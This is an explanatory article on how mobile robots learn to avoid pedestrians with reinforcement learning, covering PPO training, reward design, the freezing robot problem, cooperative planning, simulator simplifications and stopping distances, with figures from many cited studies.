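# Safe pedestrian avoidance for mobile robots with learned policies: simulators, rewards and tests

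## The task and how a robot learns it

Crowd navigation is the problem of driving a mobile robot to a destination through a space where people are walking. Delivery robots, cleaning machines and guide robots all face it. Work on the problem goes back to the late 1990s, when the tour-guide robots RHINO and MINERVA drove among museum visitors in Germany and the United States, according to the survey *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025). The early systems followed hand-written rules. Many research groups now use reinforcement learning, in which a program steers a simulated robot through a very large number of trips, receives a numerical score after each movement, and changes its own parameters to raise the scores. Training produces a policy, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into its next movement.

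The main attraction of a learned policy is its speed once the robot is in use. A planner that works out how several people will react to the robot and to each other has to do heavy computation while the robot is moving. In *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016) proposed doing that computation beforehand, in training. Their system, CADRL, trained in under three hours on an ordinary computer and then took 5.7 milliseconds per decision when one other agent was present.

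### One trip through a crowd

For example, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drove a small wheeled robot outdoors for *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*. A lidar, which measures distances with a rotating laser, scans the surroundings six times a second. A neural network picks out the people in each scan, a tracker follows each person from scan to scan, and a predictor forecasts their paths a few steps ahead. The policy receives these positions and forecasts, along with the robot's own motion and goal, and returns a velocity along each of two horizontal axes. The motors carry out this command after some clipping and smoothing, and the cycle repeats.

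The policy therefore works from a list of detected people and never from the raw scan. It has no information about anyone the detector misses, and Yao and colleagues list missed detections among their system's limits.

Training happens almost entirely in simulation because an untrained policy cannot safely practise around real pedestrians. The simulators usually represent the robot and the people as discs on a flat floor. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (Li and Garcke, 2026) describes a version in which the policy issues a new command every quarter of a second. One simulated trip, or episode, ends when the robot reaches its goal, its disc overlaps a person's disc, or time runs out.

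### State, observation and return

The state is a full description of the scene at one moment. Chen and colleagues divide each agent's part of it into observable variables (position, velocity and radius), which others can measure, and hidden variables (goal, preferred speed and heading), which are available only to the agent itself. The robot's observation therefore contains its own full state but only the observable variables of other agents.

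A robot cannot observe everything that determines what people will do next. Two pedestrians may walk towards it from the same place at the same speed, one heading straight on and the other about to turn across its path into a doorway. The robot observes the same thing in both cases but should respond differently. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for acting step by step when part of the state is hidden. Limited sensor range hides more of the state, and some quantities that are treated as observable are hard to measure in practice. For that reason, *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2020) leaves people's velocities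 and radii out of the policy's input. Many papers still model the task as an ordinary, fully observed decision process, then use a network with memory or a trajectory predictor to recover some of what the robot cannot see.

At each time step t the policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in the situation s. The action is normally a velocity. The simulator moves everyone forward by one step and issues a reward r, which is positive on arrival, negative for a collision and, in many designs, zero at nearly every other step. Training does not aim at the next reward alone but at the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones marked down:

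R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how steeply a reward's value falls with delay, and so makes the robot hurry. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives a reward of 1 for arrival and uses a γ of 0.9, applied per second for a robot with a preferred speed of one metre per second. Arriving after ten seconds is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and arriving after twenty seconds only 0.12. The paper's best-known model took 10.55 seconds on average in one set of tests, with no failures, and its average return was 0.338, close to what discounting alone would give.

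The value of a state, V(s), is the average return the robot would get if it started there and followed its policy. The value is high when the path to the goal is clear and low when two people are closing in from either side.

### A training cycle

The usual training algorithm in recent work is proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO first runs the current policy in several copies of the simulator at once. *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind a system and benchmark now known as CrowdNav++, used 16 copies. Because the policy outputs probabilities, the robot may act differently in the same situation, which lets the algorithm compare different actions.

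Next comes the scoring. Alongside the policy, the algorithm trains a second output, the critic, to estimate V(s). The critic supplies an expectation against which to judge each action:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Suppose the critic assigns the current state a value of 0.50. The robot brakes for someone, receives zero reward, and reaches a state with a value of 0.56. With γ at 0.99, δ is about +0.05, so braking turned out slightly better than expected. The benefit of a sidestep may show only several steps later, so PPO adds up the δ values of the following steps with shrinking weights. The total is an estimate of the action's advantage.

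The update then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of actions with a negative one. The advantages come from a limited batch of experience, and a large change based on them can ruin a working policy. PPO's own contribution is to discourage such changes. It takes the ratio between an action's new and old probability, and its objective stops rewarding changes that push this ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If an action had a probability of 0.30, raising it above 0.36 in that round would not improve the objective. Schulman and colleagues tested this limit on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with the band and −0.39 without any limit, which is worse than the random policy.

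The updated policy replaces the old one, the program collects new experience, and the cycle repeats. Liu and colleagues trained CrowdNav++ for 20 million time steps of a quarter of a second each, or about 58 days of simulated time.

The robot can learn from this cycle only if it sometimes succeeds. Everett, Chen and How (2018), in *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed that an untrained agent wanders and almost never obtains a positive reward. They first spent less than five minutes training their network to copy examples from an earlier system, then started reinforcement learning.

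PPO is a policy-gradient method, so training adjusts the action probabilities directly. CADRL and several of its successors are value-based: the network learns only V(s), and the robot uses it to compare a set of candidate velocities. For each candidate, the robot predicts where it and the people around it will be one step later, then picks the velocity that leads to the state with the highest value. CADRL predicted people's positions by assuming that they would hold their recent velocity for one second. Everett and colleagues report that training failed to converge when they made this interval much shorter or longer. The assumption is also less accurate in larger crowds, because people keep adjusting to each other. A policy-gradient method doesn't need this forecast to choose an action, and it handles a continuous range of velocities more easily. PPO's critic does estimate values, but only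 to score actions during training. Kabir and Mysorewala classify methods that learn both a policy and a value function separately, as actor-critic.

### From two agents to a crowd

A standard neural network takes an input of fixed length, but the number of people around a robot keeps changing. Much of the work on these methods has gone into finding ways to handle a varying number of people.

CADRL learned to avoid only one neighbour at a time. Its network learned first from 500 example trajectories generated with Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), a geometric rule that gives each agent half the responsibility for avoiding another, and then from two agents practising around each other. In a crowd, the robot evaluated every candidate velocity against each neighbour separately and scored it by the worst result. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that this only approximates a true crowd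 model, since it leaves out how people's actions combine. A follow-up, *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), added customs such as passing on the right.

Everett and colleagues used a recurrent network, a type developed for sequences such as sentences. It processes the neighbours one at a time and produces a summary of fixed length, however many there are. Such networks tend to retain the latest input best, so they entered the nearest person last. This order is based on the assumption that the nearest person matters most, which is wrong if that person is walking away.

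SARL, a 2018 system by Chen and colleagues, replaced the ordering with attention. Its network computes a weight for each person from their position, speed and direction, and adds up the weighted descriptions. In one scene, it gave the largest weight to a person who was likely to come closest to the robot within a few steps, although someone else was closer at the time. In 500 test trips among simulated people who did not react to the robot, CADRL succeeded in 78 percent, a recurrent network in 95 percent and SARL in all of them.

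Later policies used graph networks, which represent each agent as a point and join the points with lines. In *Robot Navigation in Crowds by Graph Convolutional Networks with Attention*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) learned the weights on the lines from recordings of where human observers looked. DS-RNN, by Liu and colleagues (2020), added links through time, which gave the policy a memory of how the scene had developed. They also dropped the ORCA examples, arguing that a policy that starts by imitating ORCA inherits its faults. All robot-person pairs shared one set of parameters, so the network did not grow with the crowd. However, each trained network worked only for a fixed total number of people, a limitation they acknowledge.

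CrowdNav++ used a mask, a list of ones and zeros, to exclude people outside sensor range from the calculation. It also used attention between people to model how they influence each other, and fed the policy their predicted positions for the next five steps. The full system succeeded in 89 percent of trips through a varied crowd, against 77 percent without the attention between people and 67 percent without the predictions and the reward term based on them.

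Most PPO policies draw a velocity from a bell curve, which has a single peak. When passing a person on the left and on the right are equally good, that peak must lie either on one side or in between, where the person is standing. Li and Garcke instead use a diffusion policy, which refines random noise in stages into an action and can produce either choice. It generates five velocities at a time, covering 1.25 seconds, and the robot carries out the first before planning again. Their results suggest that planning several steps ahead helped more than the added flexibility of the distribution. In a walled version of the benchmark, a diffusion policy producing one action at a time succeeded in 73.7 percent of trips, no better than CrowdNav++ at 74.5 percent, while the five-step version reached 84.7 percent.

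### How tests score a trip

The percentages above are success rates, the share of test trips on which the robot reached its goal in time. The collision rate is the share of trips with at least one collision, and the timeout rate is the share that ran out of time. If a collision ends the trip, the three rates add up to 100 percent. The rates need to be read together because a robot that hardly moves may hit few people. Yao and colleagues tested a robot steered by the social force model, a rule based on attraction to the goal and repulsion from people. It collided on 21 percent of trips, reached its goal on only 16 percent, and timed out on 63 percent.

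The definitions also differ between papers. *CoCoNav* (2026) records a collision when the distance to a pedestrian falls below a threshold, so its collision rate depends on that threshold. Zhou and colleagues set a time limit of 30 seconds, Li and Garcke set one of 50 seconds, and *HiCrowd* (2026) allows three times the duration of a straight run to the goal. The same slow, cautious policy could time out under one limit and succeed under another. *HiCrowd* also reports a freezing frequency, the percentage of time steps at which the robot's velocity is zero.

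The intrusion time ratio measures how often the robot gets in people's way, whether or not it touches them. CrowdNav++ defines it for one trip as c/C, where C is the number of time steps in the trip and c is the number of steps at which the robot overlaps a position that someone will actually occupy within the next five steps. A trip of 60 steps with three such steps has a ratio of 5 percent, and the published figure is the average over all test trips. A low ratio does not prove that a robot is safe. In the main comparison by Yao and colleagues, ORCA had the lowest ratio, 1.1 percent, but still collided on more than a quarter of its trips.

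All of these figures depend on crowd density, measured here in people per square metre. The CrowdNav++ benchmark places 20 people in a square of 12 by 12 metres, a density of 0.14. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) calls 0.1 low and 0.2 high. In *EvoPlan* (2026), which tested a conventional local planner in a three-dimensional simulator, collisions began at around 0.016, roughly a ninth of the CrowdNav++ density.

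## Why people are harder to avoid than obstacles

A robot can plan a path around a pillar once and then follow it, but with a pedestrian it has to infer where the person is going from the steps they have taken so far. In *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017) started with a list of places where people in the scene might be going. For each place, their program calculated how probable the observed steps would be if the person were heading there, and weighted the destinations accordingly. The method works only for places on the list, so it doesn't cover someone who stops to answer a phone.

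Forecasts of people's movements are still poor at close quarters. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), 80 people, working in pairs, built towers of blocks around a square workspace 3.5 metres wide while a robot drove among them. Forecasts reached 4.8 seconds ahead, and their average error was between 0.93 and 1.51 metres, depending on the method and the site, even though motion-capture cameras gave the robot everyone's position. A neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians was no more accurate than assuming that people keep their present velocity. Average error also doesn't distinguish between more and less dangerous mistakes. Underestimating someone's speed can make it look safe to pass in front of them, while overestimating it by the same amount may only make the robot wait briefly.

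People also react to the robot and to each other. If a robot steers left to clear someone coming towards it, a second person walking behind the first may swerve to avoid the robot, and a third may then have to make room for the second. Avoiding people can also push a robot into other obstacles. *CoopUQ* (2026) reports 48 indoor trials of a multi-robot system with one to three pedestrians who had no instructions to avoid the robots. When people surrounded a robot and blocked its free space, it could hit a wall.

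A navigation error can injure someone who never agreed to take part. Stratton and colleagues used two robots, weighing 24.5 and 226.8 kilograms, and capped both at 0.3 metres per second for safety. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so at an ordinary walking pace of 1.3 metres per second the heavier robot would have almost nineteen times as much as at the capped speed.

Serious errors are rare, so there is little data on them. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, describes the largest early trial in a real crowd, with 488 runs collected over about three months in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). The researchers could not let the robot hit a diner, so they counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone, neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and the operator had to stop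 the robot. Even 488 runs without a collision would not rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a true rate of one collision in about 160 trips. At that rate, a robot making 50 trips a day would hit someone roughly every three days.

### How a robot freezes

A conventional planner forecasts where everyone will be and then searches for a path through the remaining space. The forecast becomes less certain further into the future. If the robot's tracker has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 0.1 metres in a person's position and 0.3 metres per second in their velocity, the uncertainty in position is about 0.32 metres after one second and 1.2 metres after four. At four seconds, a planner that stays two standard deviations away must avoid a circle almost five metres wide around each person. Three such circles side by side would span the 12-metre square of the CrowdNav++ benchmark, which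 holds 20 people. Random changes of pace and direction widen the circles further.

Once the circles showing where pedestrians might be merge across the robot's route, the planner rejects every way forward. The robot stops, turns back and forth between two headings, or sets off on a long detour. This is the freezing robot problem. Waiting may not help, because each new forecast spreads out again from the latest observations. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, point out that the crowd may also hide the landmarks the robot uses to locate itself, so that it becomes lost as well as stuck.

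### The argument for cooperation

More accurate forecasts would shrink the circles, and much early work aimed at exactly that. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, argued that it could not cure freezing. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, his doctoral thesis, sets out the reasoning in full. The planner gives each possible robot path r an expected cost:

J(r) = ∫ c(r, h₁, …, hₙ) p(h₁, …, hₙ) dh₁ … dhₙ

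Here h₁ to hₙ are the paths of the n people, p is the forecast, and c is a cost that rises with the length of the robot's path and with collisions. The planner chooses the path with the lowest J, follows the first part of it, and plans again when new observations arrive. Freezing occurs when even the lowest J is too high.

Now suppose the forecast is perfect. All the probability falls on the paths people will actually take, and J(r) reduces to the cost of driving among those fixed paths. Each additional person still takes up some of the fixed floor area, so the lowest cost rises as the crowd grows, until no acceptable path remains. Uncertainty can only make this worse, by spreading the risk over more of the floor.

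A robot may meet three friends walking side by side down a corridor. If it treats their paths as fixed, they block its way, however accurately it knows those paths. In reality, they would probably move apart to let it through. "Perfect" prediction in this argument therefore means perfect knowledge of paths that do not depend on the robot, since a forecast that included the friends' response would already contain a model of cooperation. The argument also does not establish a density at which freezing must begin, and Trautman accepts that precise individual forecasts are enough in a sufficiently sparse crowd.

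His alternative is to forecast the robot's path and everyone else's together:

p(r, h₁, …, hₙ) = (1/Z) · ψ · p(r) · p(h₁) · … · p(hₙ)

The separate terms describe where each agent would go alone, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Cooperation enters through ψ, which contains the factor 1 − α exp(−d²/2s²) for every pair of agents at every time step. Here d is the distance between the two agents, s sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 for two agents in the same place and 0.99 for two agents 3s apart. This makes combinations of paths that collide very improbable, and combinations in which everyone gives way a little relatively more probable. The robot picks the most probable combination, makes its own next move in it, and repeats the calculation.

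The cafeteria trial compared this approach with a planner that had a detailed model of where diners were likely to go but no cooperation term. The robot had to cross six metres of floor at lunchtime. The planner without cooperation was unsafe in 63 percent of 126 runs. A cooperative planner with a simpler model of destinations was unsafe in 28 percent of 89 runs, and one with the detailed model was unsafe in 19 percent of 108. Adding cooperation reduced unsafe runs more than improving the individual forecasts did, as expected from the argument. According to Trautman and colleagues, the planner without cooperation often made the robot creep along the walls in search of free space, and the robot could not steer precisely enough to do that safely.

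The trial has weaknesses as a safety test. Trautman himself decided when to make the emergency stops, and an operator who stayed within a few metres of the robot probably affected how the diners moved. All of these planners consistently failed above 0.8 people per square metre.

### When a person does not give way

A robot that expects others to make room could drive into someone who does not. Trautman rejects as dangerous a model that treats people's paths simply as a response to whatever the robot does, because the robot then appears to control the crowd, and its best plan may be to drive straight ahead. In the joint model, the robot gives way too, and its expectation of cooperation is only a starting assumption. As it approaches someone who keeps walking straight, the person's observed steps gradually outweigh that assumption, and the robot steers around them.

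The cafeteria robot had plenty of time to make this correction. Its top speed was 0.3 metres per second and it could stop in half a second, which with steady braking gives a stopping distance of less than 10 centimetres. At 1.3 metres per second, a robot braking at the same rate would need about 1.4 metres to stop. To be equally safe, a faster robot must therefore recognise an uncooperative person much earlier or brake much harder.

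People may also cooperate less than such models expect. Stratton and colleagues scored how much people and the robot each contributed to avoiding collisions. A positive score means moving to prevent a collision, zero means making no difference, and a negative score means moving closer to one. People scored lower than the robot at both test sites. At the University of Michigan, the robot averaged 0.03 and people averaged −0.04, which means people tended to move slightly further into the robot's way. At the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse, the robot averaged 0.18 and people averaged 0.02.

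This made forecasts less accurate for CoHAN, a planner that assumes equal cooperation. Its average forecasting error was 0.95 metres in Toulouse but 1.51 metres in Michigan, where assuming that everyone would stand still was slightly more accurate. The study does not support a return to improving individual forecasts either, because lower forecasting error did not bring higher productivity for the people or for the human-robot team.

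Stratton and colleagues suspect that the robot's size played a part, since the Michigan robot was the small one and people could easily ignore it, but they cannot separate size from other differences between the sites. The cafeteria trial offers some support for their suspicion. Its first robot carried a camera and a laptop, and diners hardly noticed it at densities above 0.3 people per square metre. The researchers then enlarged it to about the size of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face, and people responded well.

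A cooperation model must allow for people who do little or nothing to avoid the robot, and the robot needs room to stop when it meets them. A learned policy usually has no explicit formula for cooperation and instead learns from how much its simulated pedestrians yield. This is one reason some simulations, such as the one in *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026), include people who ignore the robot.

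### Trouble at lower densities

The cafeteria trial also included a simple planner that drove straight towards the goal and only adjusted its speed. It was always safe by design, but it could make no progress above 0.55 people per square metre. In *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) argue that this kind of freezing is only the extreme case of a wider problem, and that robots become overcautious or overaggressive in much thinner crowds. They cite a later paper by Trautman and colleagues on robot navigation in dense crowds, which found that performance degraded threefold between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. The original cafeteria results support this argument, since the planner without cooperation was already unsafe in more than half of its runs at 0.3 people per square metre.

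Sun and colleagues trace the problem to robots misjudging how willing a person is to share space. They call this willingness flexibility, and represent it as the spread of a bell curve around the path the person would take if nobody else were there. In their example, a robot and a pedestrian approach a door from opposite sides, and the door is wide enough for both. A robot that forecasts first and plans afterwards expects the person to walk straight through the middle, so it dodges unnecessarily. A robot that plans both paths together, but assumes the person is as flexible at the door as in open space, expects them to slow down and then dart through the gap, and plans an equally abrupt move for itself. The two pass smoothly only when the model lets both agents' flexibility change from moment to moment.

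This case shows a possible cause but not how often it occurs. It involves one robot and one pedestrian, and Sun and colleagues call it anecdotal. Other work supports the broader claim that trouble starts well before a robot stops. In the simulated factory of *EvoPlan*, the robot kept about a metre from people at a density of 0.008. As the crowd thickened, it gave up clearance to keep moving. It averaged about 2.5 collisions per run at a density of 0.041, which is less than a thirteenth of the density at which the simple cafeteria planner came to a halt. Robots can also be overcautious when few people are present. *CoopUQ* attributes its timeouts mainly to robots slowing down or going back and forth among furniture and one to three walking people.

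### Frozone

*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) presented an early method for keeping a robot out of places where it might freeze. The method uses a depth camera to track people in a square area ahead of the robot. It picks out those likely to block the robot, such as people crossing towards its path, approaching head-on or walking more slowly than it. It then forecasts their positions a short time ahead and draws the smallest convex shape that contains all those positions, called the potential freezing zone. For a single person, the zone is a circle.

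If the robot's current velocity would take it into the zone and too close to the nearest of these people, Frozone turns the robot by the smaller of two angles. The first angle takes the robot clear of the zone while keeping it as near as possible to its goal. The second points it at the nearest person's current position, which lets it pass behind someone who is walking across its path. Frozone doesn't rely on people giving way when it calculates either angle.

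Sathyamoorthy and colleagues combined Frozone with a learned collision-avoidance policy. In one simulated test, a pedestrian started three metres away, walked towards the robot and stopped in front of it. The learned policy alone and two other methods froze every time, but the combination never did. Learned policies can therefore freeze too, and a very large collision penalty may also cause freezing. These freezing rates come from tests with a single pedestrian, but freezing is mainly a problem in crowds. In a simulated corridor with 15 people, the combination reached its goal without a collision in 60 percent of attempts, compared with 40 percent for the best alternative. In one of the four crowd scenarios, another learned method did better, succeeding in 70 percent of attempts compared with 60 percent for the combination.

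Frozone is meant for densities of up to one person per square metre. Above that, the combined system switches it off and uses the learned policy's velocities unchanged. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that Frozone cannot eliminate freezing unless people cooperate. A follow-up paper, *CoMet* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2021), calls Frozone too conservative for dense crowds and notes that it may cut through groups of friends or families because it treats everyone as a separate obstacle. The new method estimates how close-knit each group is from its size and its members' spacing, walking speed and face direction. The robot goes around close-knit groups and, in dense crowds, passes between the members of loose ones, assuming they will make room.

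Freezing remains an active problem. *HiCrowd* has the robot follow a group already moving its way, and reports that the methods it was compared with tend to get stuck when a dense crowd comes towards the robot. It is hard to tell how far any of these remedies extends the range of crowd densities a robot can handle safely. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report controlled densities, or tests at densities higher than those used in development.

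## What a kinematic simulator includes and leaves out

Most of the policies described so far learned to avoid people in a kinematic simulator, which represents motion but not the forces that cause it. The robot has a position, a size and a velocity, but no mass, motors or brakes. CrowdNav is a widely used two-dimensional example that Chen and colleagues built for SARL in 2018. CrowdNav++ is a harder version.

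### One time step

At each step of CrowdNav++, the policy chooses a velocity for the robot's disc, and each simulated person's own rule, ORCA in this benchmark, chooses one for theirs. The simulator then moves every disc in a straight line:

new position = old position + velocity × Δt

Liu and colleagues assume that the robot and pedestrians reach their chosen velocities immediately and keep them until the next step. In a 0.25-second step, a robot moving at 1 metre per second advances 25 centimetres, and a person walking at 1.5 metres per second advances 37.5 centimetres.

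The simulator then checks for collisions. Two discs overlap when the distance between their centres is less than the sum of their radii. Checking only at the end of each step can miss a brief contact. Suppose a robot with a radius of 0.2 metres and a person with a radius of 0.3 metres pass in opposite directions at the speeds above, on parallel lines 0.45 metres apart. If the person is 0.31 metres ahead of the robot when the step starts, they are about 0.31 metres behind it when the step ends. The centres are about 0.55 metres apart at both moments, but they come within 0.45 metres in between, which is less than the 0.5 metres needed to avoid contact. Chen and colleagues avoid this error by using the smallest separation at any time during the step.

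The simulator then issues the reward and either ends the episode or starts the next step. People who have arrived somewhere get a new destination, so the crowd keeps moving. In the version that Li and Garcke describe, each person also has a 50 percent chance every second of changing destination on the way. Their settings are typical of work on this benchmark:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Floor | 12 by 12 metres |
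| Number of people | 20 |
| Robot radius | 0.2 metres |
| Robot top speed | 1 metre per second |
| People's radii | 0.3 to 0.5 metres |
| People's top speeds | 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second |
| Sensor range | 6 metres |
| Time step | 0.25 seconds |
| Time limit | 50 seconds, or 200 steps |

The original floor has no walls, so a robot can leave the square and go around the crowd. The older CrowdNav tests were also easier because people started on a circle with a radius of 4 metres and crossed to the opposite side, and the robot could observe all of them at any distance.

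### Why researchers use such a simple model

Kinematic simulation is fast. *IR-SIM* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for training SARL with five simulated people. For each decision, the original CrowdNav simulator took about 7 milliseconds and the neural network about 28, and the whole training run took seven hours. When the researchers switched to their own two-dimensional simulator, ran 16 worlds at once and used a graphics card, training took about half an hour and produced an equally good policy. Changing the simulator alone saved less than an hour, so most of the gain came from processing many worlds together.

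Short training runs make it practical to train the same method several times from different random starting values, which helps separate a real improvement from luck. Li and Garcke did this with three runs of each learned method in their walled version of the benchmark.

Simulated tests are also repeatable. Reusing a seed, a number that fixes the simulator's random choices, can give every policy the same starting positions and destinations. Li and Garcke tested each policy on 500 scenes with seeds they had not used in training. Real crowds differ from one test to the next, so one robot may do better than another only because it met fewer people. Simulation also protects real pedestrians from an untrained policy's mistakes.

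### Setting velocity or setting acceleration

In control theory, the CrowdNav robot is a single integrator. Its command u sets its velocity directly, so the position p changes as

dp/dt = u

A double integrator can command only its acceleration, and its existing velocity v carries over from one moment to the next:

dp/dt = v, dv/dt = u

A single integrator can go from full speed forwards to full speed backwards in one time step. A real robot with a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² would need one second to go from 1 m/s forwards to 1 m/s backwards, and would still be moving forwards for the first half of that second.

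In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, Kim (2026) measured how much this difference matters when only the robot moves. Each trial placed ten circular obstacles at random in a 10-by-10-metre square, and the simulator advanced in steps of 0.01 seconds. The controller steered towards the goal under a naive safety constraint, which required only that the robot's predicted position be clear of the obstacles. The prediction covered one step for the single integrator and two for the double integrator, because an acceleration takes an extra step to affect position.

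The single integrator had no collisions in 100 trials. The double integrator was tested in 100 trials at each of five top speeds and collided in 87 to 93 percent of them, depending on the speed. It collided because its prediction covered far less than its braking distance. At 1 metre per second, the robot travels 2 centimetres in two steps, but it needs 10 centimetres to stop even at its maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared. By the time the constraint takes effect, a collision is unavoidable.

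A robot with inertia therefore needs a safety condition that includes its speed. For a robot approaching a wall at speed v, with maximum braking a, the distance p to the wall must satisfy

p ≥ v² / (2a)

Kim also tested control barrier functions, which limit how quickly the robot may approach the edge of a safe region. Cautious settings produced no collisions for the double integrator at any of the five speeds. The most aggressive settings produced collisions in 50 to 82 percent of trials. Kim points out that such trials can prove a setting unsafe but cannot prove it safe.

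The single integrator passed with every method because it can always avoid a fixed obstacle by commanding zero velocity. Kim calls such a system passively safe. A new safety method that succeeds only on such a robot, among fixed obstacles, has not had a difficult test.

### Why stopping is not enough among people

Crowd navigation is harder than Kim's obstacle test even for a single integrator, because a person can walk into a robot that has stopped. The gap between them changes at a rate of

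robot's speed away from the person − person's speed towards the robot

Kim uses the term "virtual drift" for the person's contribution to the closing speed. The person's walking shrinks the gap even if the robot stays still, and the robot cannot control how fast. Any guarantee must therefore assume a limit on walking speed, and the robot must be fast enough to compensate. In the CrowdNav++ settings, the robot is often too slow. If someone walks straight towards it at 1.5 metres per second and it backs away at top speed, the gap still closes at 0.5 metres per second.

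The robot can move aside instead if it starts early enough. If the person has a radius of 0.5 metres and walks at that speed, a robot moving directly sideways at 1 metre per second must start while the gap between the two discs is at least 0.56 metres. Another person standing beside the robot could block its path. A robot that can change velocity instantly may therefore still hit someone in a crowd, and in Kim's separate crowd simulations a single-integrator robot did hit moving obstacles.

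Knowing where pedestrians will move does not prevent every failure either. Liu and colleagues gave one version of their policy everyone's true positions for the next five steps, and it still failed in 10 percent of trips through their more varied crowd. A better policy might have avoided some of those failures, so the result does not show that one trip in ten was impossible to complete.

Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, examined what happened just before each collision. They trained a wheeled service robot in a physics-based simulator, in a walled room with up to ten people. The people steered around the robot if it was close and in front of them, but never slowed down for it. With ten people in the room, 17.4 percent of trips ended in a collision with a person, and in 38 percent of those collisions the robot was moving at less than 0.2 metres per second.

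The researchers then added a rule that stopped the robot whenever the estimated time to a collision fell below two seconds. They estimated this time by dividing the remaining gap by the speed at which it was closing. The collision rate rose to 30.9 percent, because people walked into the stopped robot. With a threshold of half a second, the rate was 16.4 percent, only slightly lower than without the rule.

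These figures depend heavily on how the simulated people behave. Malmir and colleagues consider a temporary stop the safer way to fail around real people, and suggest that their simulator and reward together discouraged waiting. A robot trained this way may keep moving when it should stop.

### What braking adds

A real robot needs time to react and distance to stop. Suppose it is travelling at 1 metre per second, takes 0.25 seconds to detect a person and apply its brakes, and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

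1 × 0.25 + 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.5 metres

The robot takes 0.25 seconds to react and another 0.5 seconds to brake. In that time, a person approaching at 1.5 metres per second covers about 1.1 metres. The robot also moves forward while reacting and braking, so it needs a gap of about 1.6 metres to stop by the time the person reaches it. If the gap is smaller, the robot is still moving when they meet, and even at 1.6 metres the person must walk around it.

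A kinematic robot with the same delay would stop instantly after 0.25 seconds. By then it would have moved 0.25 metres and the person 0.375 metres, so a gap of about 0.6 metres would be enough. Leaving out braking understates the gap needed by a metre.

That metre matters in a crowd as dense as the CrowdNav++ benchmark's. If 20 people stood at random on its floor, the nearest person's centre would be about 1.3 metres from the robot's on average, leaving about 0.7 metres between the discs. To stop in time for a fast walker at that distance, the real robot in this example could drive no faster than about 0.3 metres per second. This calculation is cautious, since the nearest person is often slower or heading elsewhere. But a policy that learned to drive through these gaps at full speed may depend on stops and turns that a real robot cannot make.

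Some simulators do include these limits. In *Structured Graph Network for Constrained Robot Crowd Navigation with Low Fidelity Simulation* (2024), the policy commands accelerations, and the simulated robot moves with the dynamics of a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot.

A disc that can move in any direction is also unrealistically easy to steer. Robots with two driven wheels have to turn before they can move sideways. Malmir and colleagues simulated one that turns at up to 0.8 radians per second, so a quarter turn takes almost two seconds. It also never reverses, because its sensors face forwards. When Liu and colleagues ran their trained policy on a TurtleBot among one to four people, 3 of the 18 trials failed, all because the robot turned too widely and hit a wall.

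### Sensing, bodies and contact

The CrowdNav++ robot knows the position of everyone within range, including anyone hidden behind another person. A real lidar cannot detect the hidden person. If that person steps out a metre from a robot travelling at full speed, the gap is shorter than the 1.6 metres in the braking example.

*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) lists perfect knowledge of people's positions and velocities among the unrealistic assumptions of earlier work. Its simulator is still two-dimensional, but it gives the robot a lidar scan in which people and obstacles can hide each other. The simulator adds random errors to the distances and replaces some readings with the sensor's maximum range. A neural network then estimates where people are and how they are moving.

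The researchers also tested older policies with this detector. In an open space with moving and stationary people, SARL hit a stationary person in 20 percent of trips and CADRL in 36 percent, because the detector sometimes missed stationary people. Neither hit anyone who was moving. The new policy had no collisions in this test. It also receives information directly from the scan, so it can avoid something the detector has not recognised as a person.

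A disc is also a rough substitute for a body. A radius of 0.3 to 0.5 metres leaves some space around most people's shoulders, but the disc doesn't represent swinging arms, a suitcase or a pushchair. It also leaves out face and posture, which might show that someone is about to turn.

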